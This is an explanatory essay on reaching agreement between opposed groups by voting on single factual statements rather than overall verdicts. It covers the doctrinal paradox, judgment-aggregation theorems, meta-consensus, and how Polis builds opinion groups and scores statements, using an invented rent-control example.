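# Seeking agreement between opposed groups on single factual statements instead of overall conclusions

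## Agreement on a conclusion and agreement on its parts

People who disagree politically sometimes have to answer a question together, on a committee, in a public consultation or on an expert panel. The organisers usually ask them to approve one overall conclusion, but can instead have them vote on short, separate statements and keep the ones that every side accepts. Polis, an open-source web application for gathering opinions, works this way. Participants write short statements, "ideally expressing a single position or opinion" (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*), and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements.

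Suppose a city brought in rent control some years ago, and the council now asks residents whether the policy made housing worse. "It made housing worse" and "The effects were mixed" are both verdicts, meaning overall conclusions that answer the whole disputed question. "The number of flats for rent fell" answers only part of the question, and people on both sides might accept it. The argument for asking about the parts starts from the worry that a verdict worded so that opposed groups can all approve it may have very little content.

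### How a text can pass with little in it

Many international bodies decide by consensus, which usually means that a proposal passes unless a member blocks it. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model such a body as a game in which each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. A proposer who expects a veto can ask for less. Each member has a limit, the most demanding proposal it will let through, and the lowest limit determines what can pass, however many members object. The record then shows that the proposal passed, but not who was in favour, who gave way, or how much the proposer gave up beforehand. In the records of the Antarctic Treaty meetings, where each voting state can block a decision, states adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting that first received them, compared with 38% of proposals for new ones.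 Revisions may simply be more routine, but the model would also predict this gap.

Expert panels have a similar problem. According to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), as panel members pursue consensus, their answers can become more general and lose the conditions and caveats that make expert opinion valuable.

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 students in the United States to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, and offered a $50 bonus for the drafts with the most support. A language model predicted that support from interviews with 90 people. Some students could open each interviewee's profile and hear their reasons, while the others saw only the distribution of predicted support. One student without the profiles described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Both groups ended at roughly 70–75% predicted support, but the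 drafts written without profiles scored lower for quality (0.35 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1), a difference just short of statistical significance. The two groups' drafts hardly differed in specificity. The experiment is therefore better evidence that support is a poor guide to quality than that vague drafts get more support.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence against the idea that vague wording increases agreement. It defines ambiguity as the degree to which readers disagree about what a text implies in concrete cases. To measure this, it asks raters whether a policy permits or prohibits each case in a list, then averages their disagreement. The paper used language models as raters to score statements from four Polis consultations in Taiwan and Austria, and the more ambiguous statements did not win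 more support across the opposing groups. It also scored joint statements that an AI system had written for small British discussion groups. People strongly agreed less often with the more ambiguous statements and slightly agreed more often, while the share who disagreed barely changed. These results are open to some doubt because the simulated raters matched human ones only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48, on a single topic).

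But a text can be clear and still have almost no content. "Some rents changed" is unambiguous but uninformative, because it rules out little and barely helps to answer the question asked. Dong and colleagues measured whether readers agree on what a text implies, not how much it implies. A proposer who asks for less, as in the Antarctic model, can remove a proposal's content while keeping every word clear. The worry about verdicts therefore remains, as a worry about how much content they have.

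### Moving down to the parts

Lawyers knew of this remedy long before anyone built software for it. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) contrasts two ways in which people who disagree can still agree. They can agree on an abstraction and leave the cases open, as legislators do when they require regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable". Officials who took no part in the bargain then have to decide what the word means. Or people can agree on something particular and leave the theory open. For example, three people may support the same rule protecting an endangered species, one for nature's sake, another for ecological stability, and a third because the species might yield a medicine. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how courts habitually use the second approach. Judges who cannot agree on a principle look for agreement on something more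 specific.

Voting on statements also moves to more specific questions, but it produces a different kind of agreement. Sunstein's judges agree on who wins the case without reconciling their deeper reasons, whereas the residents of the invented city would agree on some of the grounds for a decision and leave the decision itself open.

For this to work, each statement has to be atomic, making only one assertion, so that a vote on it has one meaning. A resident who votes against "Rents rose more slowly but flats disappeared" may be rejecting either half. But splitting a statement can lose agreement when its parts form a bargain. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 120 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders who agreed on joint demands to world leaders in 2024. Their top-ranked demand was "An immediate ceasefire and release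 of all hostages", which at least 90% of the participants on each side supported. Separate votes on the ceasefire and on the hostages might have gone differently, because some people may have accepted one for the sake of the other.

"Each side" here means each opinion group, a set of people who tend to vote alike. Polis finds these groups by running a clustering algorithm on the votes. Konya and colleagues instead fixed three groups in advance: Jewish Israelis, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians from Gaza or the West Bank. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, acknowledges on its page *Opinion Group* that there is no one right way to find the groups. Cross-group agreement is the degree to which every opinion group, and not only the majority, accepts a statement. Bridging means ranking statements by cross-group agreement instead of total approval.

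### Four kinds of statement

People often vote on sentences of quite different kinds in a single list. For the rent control question the list might include:

- descriptive facts, about how things are or were: "The number of flats for rent fell"
- causal claims, about what brought something about: "Rent control caused the fall"
- value judgements, about what is good, fair or important: "Protecting sitting tenants matters more than helping newcomers"
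- proposals, about what someone should do: "The council should end rent control"

Evidence can settle the first two kinds. A clerk can count the flats on offer in two different years. The causal claim is harder because it requires an estimate of how many flats there would have been without the policy, perhaps from similar cities that never had one. Economists may argue over that estimate for years, but the answer does not depend on what anybody wants. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which sorts posts from an online debate forum, puts causal claims and plain descriptions in the same class because evidence, data or logic could in principle resolve the disagreement.

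*TRACE* (2026) distinguishes value judgements from causal claims in an argument for removing advertisements. Studies bear on whether removal would reduce deception and harm, but the argument also needs a value premise, which is "not resolvable by evidence". One can accept this and still think that moral sentences can be true or false, as cognitivists do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*. But even a cognitivist cannot look up in a register whether sitting tenants matter more than newcomers. A council adopts or rejects proposals, and whether a proposal is wise depends on facts, causes and values together.

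Many sentences combine several kinds of claim. "It made housing worse" contains a causal claim and a standard for what counts as worse. Ordinary readers also find it difficult to tell factual statements from opinions. In Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, a little over 5,000 US adults classified five factual and five opinion statements, and only 26% correctly identified all five factual statements.

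Researchers also differ on what counts as a claim. Broadly, it is an assertion that a person or a model extracts from a longer text, but which assertions qualify depends on the project. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, split AI answers into minimal facts, or "atomic claims", for fact-checking and discard opinions such as "Stephen Hawking is the greatest scientist in history." *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), on political talk in social media, requires a claim to make a point or take a stance. It therefore includes "Trump is great" and excludes "It's raining", whereas Zhang, Fan and colleagues would do the reverse.

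People can agree on a purely factual statement that is false. If the city's register later showed that the number of flats for rent had risen, the residents who agreed that flats had disappeared would be wrong. Agreement across a divide can still carry some weight as evidence, because supporters of rent control concede something awkward for them when they accept that flats disappeared. But both sides may have read the same mistaken newspaper report. The danger of agreeing on something false is greater when a machine writes the text. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a model that drafts opinions for groups to agree on, and warns that the model was not trained specifically for factual accuracy, so a consensus text could contain false information.

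### Two ways to score agreement

Let *a* be the share of group A that agrees with a statement, and *b* the share of group B. The simplest score is the lower of the two, min(*a*, *b*). Konya and colleagues call it max-min agreement, because the organisers look for the statements whose lowest rate is highest. The other simple score is the product, *a* × *b*, which equals the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, both agree. Polis uses a version of the product with a small correction for statements that have few votes.

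Neither formula includes group size, so a large group cannot outvote a small one. The two scores can rank statements differently when support is lopsided. If 60% of each group accepts one statement, while 50% of group A and everyone in group B accept another, the first scores higher by the minimum (0.60 to 0.50) and the second scores higher by the product (0.50 to 0.36). The minimum also does not change when support grows only in the friendlier group. If support there rises from 70% to 95% while the other group stays at 70%, the minimum remains 0.70 and the product rises from 0.49 to 0.67. The product shrinks as groups are added, so it is meaningful only in comparison with other products from the same set of groups. With 80% agreement in every group, the product is 0.64 for two groups and 0.33 for five, while the minimum is 0.80 in both cases.

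In practice the choice may matter less than these examples suggest, since Dong and colleagues found that the two scores were closely correlated in their Polis data. Both scores give small groups great power. A single small group united against a statement can keep its product low even if every other group unanimously supports it, which is intentional, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. But this caused a problem for Konya and colleagues when they divided people by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side. A low figure in one subgroup, perhaps only a mistaken prediction, could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide, so they added a second method to recover such statements.

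### The rent control vote

Suppose that group A in the invented city mostly supports rent control and group B mostly opposes it. All the figures are invented too.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Lowest rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It made housing worse | 20% | 85% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| The effects were mixed | 80% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Rents in controlled flats rose more slowly | 88% | 81% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
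| The number of flats for rent fell | 76% | 90% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| The loss of flats outweighed the gain to tenants | 22% | 84% | 0.22 | 0.18 |

If the groups are the same size, "It made housing worse" wins a simple majority with the support of 52.5% of residents, although four in five members of group A do not accept it. If the council instead requires 70% support in each group, it keeps "The effects were mixed" when it asks only for a verdict, and the two statements about rents and flats when it asks about the parts. Both scores put the five statements in the same order.

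The two facts are more informative than the agreed verdict. "The effects were mixed" rules out little beyond a policy that did only good or only harm. It would also be true of a city where rents jumped and new building boomed. The two facts rule out that city and identify the gain and the loss the council has to compare. But neither fact includes a figure, so the fall could be 1% or 30%. "More slowly" also needs a comparison, presumably with uncontrolled flats. Neither statement attributes anything to rent control, and the flats might have been lost for some other reason.

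Neither procedure keeps the weighing of gains against losses, which is what the council asked about. "The loss of flats outweighed the gain to tenants" fails with 22% of group A, and "The effects were mixed" is acceptable to both groups partly because it leaves open which effect was larger. The council could split the weighing further, into how much sitting tenants saved and how many households searched for a flat without finding one, and the groups might agree on some of those numbers. The remaining question would be how much a tenant's saving counts against a newcomer's lost flat, which is a value judgement.

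The result also depends on how the council defines the groups. Suppose 98% of one half of group A and 54% of the other half accept that the number of flats fell. The group's average is still 76%. If the council treats the halves as separate groups, the lowest rate drops to 54% and the statement fails, though nobody has changed a vote. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a rule that needs no groups. Under this rule, any 30% of the voters can exclude a statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the possible alternatives to it. The rule requires voters to compare statements with one another, and it selects a single text, whereas the council wanted a list.

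Five questions apply to every real case of this kind. The first is who writes the statements. In the invented city, nobody could vote on whether rent control caused the loss of flats, because nobody had written that statement. The second is who votes, and whether the groups among the voters resemble the groups in the dispute. The third is whether the statements are factual, or are values and proposals that evidence cannot check. The fourth is how the organisers score agreement and how much of it they require. The fifth is what they do with the agreed statements. The council could publish its two facts side by side, treat them as binding on its decision, or give them to someone to summarise, who might weigh them in a way the residents never agreed on.

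## The three-judge court: what agreement on the parts implies for the whole

The council in the rent control example can publish its two agreed facts without reaching an overall conclusion, but a court has to find for one party or the other. Its judges may accept every part of the case against a defendant and still reject the case as a whole.

Kornhauser and Sager, the legal scholars who identified this problem, distinguished "preference aggregation", which combines what the members of a group want, from "judgment aggregation", which combines what they believe to be correct, in *Unpacking the Court* (1986). Their best-known example of judgment aggregation is a claim for breach of contract before three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

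| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly from their own views. But the majority that accepts the contract and the majority that accepts the breach share only Judge 3. Kornhauser and Sager named this the doctrinal paradox.

If the court uses the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on each premise and the court derives its verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. If it uses the conclusion-based procedure, each judge works out a verdict alone and the court counts the verdicts, so the defendant is not liable. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out that the two procedures give the same verdict in most cases.

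When the two procedures clash, a group that votes on the parts and derives the whole can commit itself to a decision that every member rejects. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, and the group would approve the sacrifice even though all three employees oppose it.

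### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble does not come from majority voting in particular. They begin with three demands on the group's judgments:

- completeness: for every statement put to it, the group accepts either the statement or its negation
- consistency: it never accepts both
- deductive closure: it accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted

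They then add three conditions on the voting rule. It must work for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are coherent (universal domain). It must ignore who holds which view (anonymity). It must give the same result for any two statements with exactly the same supporters (systematicity). No rule can meet all these requirements if the group has to judge two independent statements, the statement that both are true, and the negation of that statement.

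The three judges are enough to show why. The statements "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a contract and a breach" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the rule must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, the court contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces the court to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. But that implies there was a contract, which the court did not accept.

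Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes this theorem as the first of a long list. The subject now has its own section in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, an article on the mathematical study of collective decisions. A later finding is that majority voting on a list of facts can produce a contradiction only if the list contains three or more statements that cannot all be true together but could be if any one were removed. The two rent control facts contain no such set, because the number of flats may or may not have fallen whether or not rents rose more slowly. A contradiction becomes possible when someone adds a verdict or summary that depends on several facts at once.

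In practice, groups escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because members vote on the premises but not on the verdict. A group that lets its chair settle such clashes gives up anonymity. A group that keeps only the statements with very high support gives up completeness, since it takes no position on the rest. List and Pettit see the appeal of a high threshold but expect that it would leave most groups unable to get anything done. The invented council is in roughly this position, since it has agreed on two facts but has not decided whether the gain was worth the loss.

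The premise-based procedure also requires the members to agree on which statements are the premises. List and Pettit note that nothing in the statements settles this. A resident who is certain that rent control helped the city may reason backwards and conclude that the number of flats cannot have fallen. In the court, the law determines which questions come first and how the answers combine. A political dispute has no such rules, which is one reason partisans can accept an awkward fact and keep their verdict.

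### Which procedure is right more often

If the question has a correct answer, the procedures can be compared by how likely they are to find it. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, make this comparison for a university department that grants tenure only to candidates good at both teaching and research. They build on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

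If each of the three judges is right about each premise with probability 0.7, independently of the other judges and of the other premise, the majority is right about a given premise with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. When both premises are true, the premise-based court reaches the right verdict only if both majorities are right, which has probability 0.784², or about 0.61. A single judge must also be right about both premises to reach the right verdict, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. If the three judges vote on the verdict instead, their majority is right with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, or about 0.49.

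If only one premise is true, the premise-based court goes wrong only by accepting both premises, with probability 0.784 × 0.216, or about 0.17. The formulas in Bovens and Rabinowicz's model give these results for all the cases:

| Probability of the right verdict | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| One premise true | 0.831 | 0.886 |
| Neither premise true | 0.953 | 0.977 |
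| Right for the right reasons, in any of these cases | 0.615 | 0.485 |

If two judges find the defendant liable, the same two judges accept both premises, so the premise-based court must also find the defendant liable. The procedures can therefore differ only when the premise-based court finds liability and the conclusion-based court rejects it. With these judges, that happens in 13% of cases if both premises are true, 6% if one is, and 2% if neither is. The conclusion-based court is stricter, which makes it more accurate when the defendant is not liable.

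The conclusion-based procedure reaches some correct verdicts by accident. If there was a contract but no breach, a judge who believes there was a breach but no contract is wrong on both points but still reaches the right verdict. When only verdicts reached without any mistake count, the premise-based procedure is always better. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove this in general and report the same result in the full version of their paper, *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006).

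When any correct verdict counts, whatever the reasons behind it, the better procedure depends on the circumstances. If each premise has an even chance of being true, the three judges reach a correct verdict with probability 0.807 under the premise-based procedure and 0.809 under the conclusion-based one. In Bovens and Rabinowicz's results, the conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are seldom true. Otherwise the premise-based procedure usually does better.

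If the court has 101 judges of the same ability instead of three, and both premises are true, the premise-based court is almost certain to be right, while the conclusion-based court is right only about 42% of the time. Each judge reaches the right verdict with probability 0.49, and a majority vote in a large group magnifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. This seems to strongly favor voting on the parts in a public consultation with hundreds of participants, but it assumes that people err independently, and members of opposed political groups often get their mistakes from the same sources. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the jury theorem still holds under some influence from opinion leaders, provided that influence is not overwhelming.

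They also raise two problems that the calculation leaves out. To block a verdict they oppose, voters can vote against a premise they believe. Residents would have a reason to deny that the number of flats had fallen if they knew that the council would respond by ending rent control. They would have less reason if nothing followed automatically from the vote.

The result can also depend on how finely the organisers split the question. Suppose 40% of residents think that landlords sold their flats, another 40% think that landlords turned them into holiday lets, and the remaining 20% think neither happened. Each explanation loses by 60% to 40%, yet 80% of residents accept that landlords did one or the other. If the organisers put only the two atomic statements to a vote, they miss a broad agreement that landlords withdrew flats from the market.

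### How much joint support a high threshold guarantees

Requiring 90% support for each statement does not guarantee that anyone accepts all of them. If ten people vote on ten statements and each person rejects a different one, every statement still wins 90% support.

In general, if a share *t* of the voters accepts each of *k* statements, the share that accepts all of them is at least 1 − *k*(1 − *t*). The share falls to this minimum when each statement has different opponents. If three statements each have 90% support, at least 70% of voters accept all three. If five statements each have 80% support, it is possible that no voter accepts all five. If ten statements each had 90% support and people rejected them independently, about 35% would accept all ten.

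In group A, 88% accept the council's first fact, that rents in controlled flats rose more slowly, and 76% accept its second, that the number of flats fell. These figures guarantee only that at least 64% accept both. The sentence "Rents in controlled flats rose more slowly and the number of flats fell" could therefore miss the council's 70% threshold, even though each half passed it. This is a failure of deductive closure, which means that a statement can follow from agreed statements without being agreed itself.

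Someone who combines agreed statements into a paragraph can easily overstate the agreement, because each "and" may reduce the number of people who accept the whole. A "therefore" is riskier still, because people may accept both facts without accepting the link between them. Some Polis users found no connection between the agreed statements.

A list can contradict itself even when each statement on it wins 90% of the vote. Suppose a different 10% of voters rejects each of nine statements, and the tenth statement is "At least one of the other nine is false". Everyone who rejects one of the nine accepts the tenth, so all ten statements win 90%, but they cannot all be true. List and Pettit give the threshold that prevents this. With *k* statements, each must win more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, which for ten statements means more than 90%. At least one voter must then accept the entire list,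 and if that voter's views are coherent, the list is too, even if only one voter in a thousand accepts all of it.

These worst cases depend on the dissent being scattered. List and Pettit describe a more favourable pattern, which they call unidimensional alignment. People can be lined up from left to right so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. For an odd number of people, majority voting then reproduces the views of the person in the middle, so the majority's views are coherent if that person's are.

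The same pattern keeps joint support high. If a statement has 90% support, its opponents must be either the leftmost tenth or the rightmost tenth of the line, so at least 80% of people accept all such statements, however many there are. Joint support can fall much lower when people each object to something different. Where everyone has voted on every statement, the organisers can count how many people accepted the whole list.

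### Agreeing on the choice without agreeing on the reasons

Judges 1 and 2 agree that the defendant is not liable, but one thinks there was no breach and the other thinks there was no contract. This resembles the incompletely theorized agreements that Sunstein recommends, in which people settle a case without settling their principles. Sunstein's judges usually also agree on a narrow, low-level explanation of the result, but his approach is still closer to the conclusion-based procedure than to a vote on the facts. Following it, the council could skip the facts and look for a specific proposal, such as exempting new buildings from rent control. Supporters might accept the exemption to protect the policy, and opponents might accept it because it limits the policy.

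A dispute over a road in northern Australia shows how agreement on facts can undo an agreement of this kind. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, divide people's views on a policy into values, beliefs and preferences about what to do. They apply this to the Bloomfield Track, which runs through a World Heritage rainforest:

| | Main value | Belief | Preference |
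|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | the local community | the road helps the community | keep the road |
| Preservationists | the environment | the road harms the environment | close the road |
| Optimists | the environment | the road helps the environment | keep the road |

Pragmatists and Optimists have an incompletely theorized agreement to keep the road. If all three groups accepted that the road harmed the environment, the Optimists would lose their main reason for keeping it and might join the Preservationists. The Pragmatists could accept the same fact and still want to keep the road. A vote on facts can therefore bring together people who share values but disagree about consequences, but it can also divide people who had agreed on a decision for different reasons.

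Scholars disagree about whether that would be a loss. Sunstein sees incompletely theorized agreements as an important source of social stability and a way for people to show one another respect. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, consider them vulnerable to changes in the issue or its framing. In their ideal, people agree on what to do if and only if they agree on values and beliefs. On this view, breaking up the alliance between Pragmatists and Optimists would be an improvement, because it would reveal what each group wanted and why. A council facing a deadline may prefer Sunstein's view.

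### Agreeing on what is credible

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose looking for meta-consensus, which is agreement about the terms of a disagreement. They do not expect people to agree on the facts. People can reach meta-consensus on values by recognising the other side's values as legitimate, or on preferences by agreeing on which options are at stake. For beliefs, they accept that a disputed belief is reasonable to hold and relevant to the decision, even if they do not hold it themselves. For example, residents near a polluted site may report illnesses that epidemiological studies fail to confirm. Officials and residents could take both kinds of evidence seriously and work on a precautionary policy without first agreeing on whether the pollution caused the illnesses.

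To find a meta-consensus, the council would have to ask residents whether a reasonable person could believe a statement and whether it matters for the decision. An ordinary vote doesn't measure this, so "Rent control caused the loss of flats" might divide residents evenly and drop off the list of agreed statements, although both sides consider it reasonable and central. Asking both questions would give the council a list of questions to investigate, including disputed causal claims like this one. Dryzek argues that meta-consensus makes a collective decision easier to reach, whatever method the group uses.

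But people can also agree that a claim is credible because someone has misled them. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that political leaders and companies can manipulate what the public takes seriously. They would therefore exclude claims supported only by science that partisans fund or carry out. Their examples are climate scepticism financed by the fossil fuel industry and what they call the "consistently alarmist" science of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental group.

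The Bloomfield Track case also shows that people can all agree on a factual claim and later reject it. In 2000, twelve citizens spent four days on a jury considering the road's future. Niemeyer and Dryzek report that, before the discussions, all twelve agreed that erosion from the track was permanently damaging the coral reefs below, and that the track was important for quick access to remote areas. Both claims had featured in the public campaigns over the road. After four days, all twelve disagreed with both. Support for closing the road also grew. At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors, and by the end seven wanted closure.

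This was a single small jury, and its members' later views were not necessarily more accurate than their first ones. But if they had voted on the opening day, they would have unanimously accepted two factual claims that they rejected by the end of the week.

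## Polis: voting on short statements

Voting in a Polis consultation is similar to that jury's opening-day vote. Participants judge statements one at a time, and the software doesn't let them discuss a statement or reply to its author.

The organiser writes a prompt, such as "What should the city do about housing?", and some seed statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants can then add their own statements of up to 140 characters. Depending on the settings, a moderator either approves each new statement before others see it or removes unsuitable ones afterwards. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined the records of 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and the median organiser wrote 23 statements before voting opened. The typical participant cast about 28 votes in four minutes, and fewer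 than one in ten came back for a second session.

*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) quotes two reasons that Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, gave for leaving out replies. In a 2022 interview, he said that most people on social media read without writing, and that clicking takes far less effort than posting. In a 2016 blog post, he gave the mathematical reason that, without replies, every participant's response to every statement fits into a table.

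### From votes to opinion groups

The table, or vote matrix, has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Small and colleagues enter an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells stay empty because most people vote on only some of the statements. In vTaiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, the average participant voted on only about 5% of them, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022). Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes cast on that statement. If 60 people agreed, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, every missing vote in that column becomes (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The software leaves out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.

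A table with hundreds of columns is hard to picture, so Polis uses principal components analysis to reduce it to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike end up close together. The first axis is the direction along which participants' votes differ most. The second, at right angles to the first, captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Suppose residents who agree that rent control protects tenants usually disagree that it drives away builders. Both statements would weigh heavily on the first axis, with opposite signs, and a resident's position on that axis would roughly reflect their support for rent control.

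Filling the gaps with average votes distorts the map, because someone who has voted on few statements lands near the centre and looks like a moderate. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person has voted on. This doubles the distance for a resident who voted on 25 of 100 statements. Small and colleagues call this treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". Polis tends to show people the most divisive statements early, so the correction can push them too far out.

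Polis then uses the k-means algorithm to sort the people on the map into groups. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are close to their own group and far from the others. A new number must come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it. Because Polis never tries a single group, it always divides participants into at least two, even if they hardly disagree.

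### Scoring a statement

For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement:

P = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near ½ when a group has cast few votes. The group-aware consensus score is the product of these estimates across all groups.

Suppose group A has 100 members, group B has 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

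| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Total approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement one | 75 | 15 | 75% | 0.54 |
| Statement two | 95 | 2 | 81% | 0.13 |

Statement one scores 76/102 × 16/22, or about 0.54. Statement two scores 96/102 × 3/22, or about 0.13. Statement two has more total approval because group A is five times as large as group B, but it scores much lower because nearly everyone in group B rejects it.

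Statement two is still useful for describing group A. Polis's representativeness score divides the estimated probability that a member of a group agrees by the same probability for everyone outside it. For statement two and group A, this is 0.941/0.136, so a member of A is about seven times as likely to agree as a member of B. For statement one, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Polis multiplies the ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a large ratio based on a few votes gets little weight, and displays the highest-scoring statements as typical of the group.

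The consensus score's only such safeguard is the added 1 and 2, and it is weak. If three people in each of two groups vote on a statement and all agree, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a statement with 300 agree votes out of 400 in each group scores 0.56.

The score also falls when Polis finds more groups. If it splits group A into two groups of 50, in which 37 and 38 people agree with statement one, the score drops from 0.54 to 0.40. If it splits A into four groups of 25, with 19, 19, 19 and 18 agreeing, the score drops to 0.21. In both cases, about three quarters of every group still agree. An organiser could remove most of this effect by taking the square root of the score for two groups, the cube root for three and the fifth root for five, which gives 0.74, 0.74 and 0.73. *Community by Design* (2025) says that the score serves a crucial goal but calls the formula "largely ad hoc".

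### How stable the groups are

The number of groups can depend on how a conversation unfolded as well as on the final votes, because Polis updates its map as votes arrive and starts each update from the previous result. Gelauff clustered the final votes from 112 conversations afresh, using Polis's own limits on the number of groups. The new number matched the one Polis had reported in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Since the consensus score multiplies one term per group, it would have had a different number of terms in more than a third of these conversations.

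The random starting point is not the cause, since different starts gave identical results 97.8% of the time. Gelauff argues that organisers should do their own analysis once voting has closed, but does not argue that the fresh groups are more correct than the reported ones. Organisers cannot reconstruct the reported groups from the files they download, because those files omit the intermediate steps.

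*Opinion Groups*, by Polis's developers at the Computational Democracy Project, explains that k-means can find fewer kinds of pattern than newer algorithms but is predictable and easy to interpret. That is a reasonable defence for a live display, but a weaker one when an organiser uses the score to choose statements for a final document, because whether a statement passes can then depend on the number of groups, which is unstable.

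### Which statements people see

Participants do not choose what to vote on next. Polis draws a statement at random from those they have not yet seen, with odds proportional to a priority score:

priority = [A × (1 − S) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A is the estimated share of voters who agree, S is the estimated share who pass, and N is the number of votes so far. E, for extremity, is how far from the centre of the map someone would land if they agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. The last factor favours new statements, because it equals 9 for a statement with no votes, 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and then approaches 1.

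The formula is lopsided because A rewards agreement and no term similarly rewards disagreement. Gelauff compares two statements with ten votes each and the same extremity. The one that everybody accepted is 121 times as likely to appear next as the one that everybody rejected, and after thirty votes it is 961 times as likely. But it is only about four times as likely to appear as a statement that splits thirty voters evenly, and a divisive statement usually makes up some of that difference through its extremity. The statements that disappear are mainly those that most people reject or skip.

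This doesn't directly inflate the consensus score, which depends on the share of voters who agree and not on how many people vote. But a statement that its first few voters happen to dislike may never reach enough people to recover. If both sides reject "Rents in controlled flats rose faster than elsewhere", they agree about something, yet the statement gets a very low score and is soon rarely shown. Participants may still see it in the list of majority opinions. Hypha's *Listening at Scale with Polis* (2021) describes this list as including statements that most people reject.

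Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, compares such algorithms to a parliament's rules of order because they govern "who says what when". The rules in Polis have changed without much notice. Gelauff found that every statement had the same priority until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.

Across the 119 conversations, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Routing may contribute to this high share, but people may also write statements that they expect others to accept. Participants' statements won majority agreement more often than the organisers' opening ones (84% against 70%). Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from the period of the bug with the others, which could separate the two explanations.

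### A platitude and a fact with the same votes

None of these formulas uses the text of a statement. Small and colleagues point out that the algorithm would work unchanged if people voted on pictures or recordings. This let Polis run in Traditional Chinese without any adaptation. But suppose 75 members of group A and 15 members of group B agree that "Everyone deserves a decent home", and the same numbers agree that "The city had 12% fewer flats for rent in 2023 than in 2019". Both statements score 0.54, although the first is a platitude that gives almost no information about rent control.

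In practice the precise fact is likely to do worse, because many residents will not know the figure and will pass. A pass counts in the denominator, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement. If half of each group agrees with the 12% figure and the other half passes, the statement scores 0.25. Statement one scored more than twice that, although a quarter of the voters passed or disagreed, and all of them may have disagreed. Passes also reduce a statement's priority, so fewer people see it. Polis is therefore poorly suited to finding facts that only informed people can confirm, unless the organiser looks at the passes separately.

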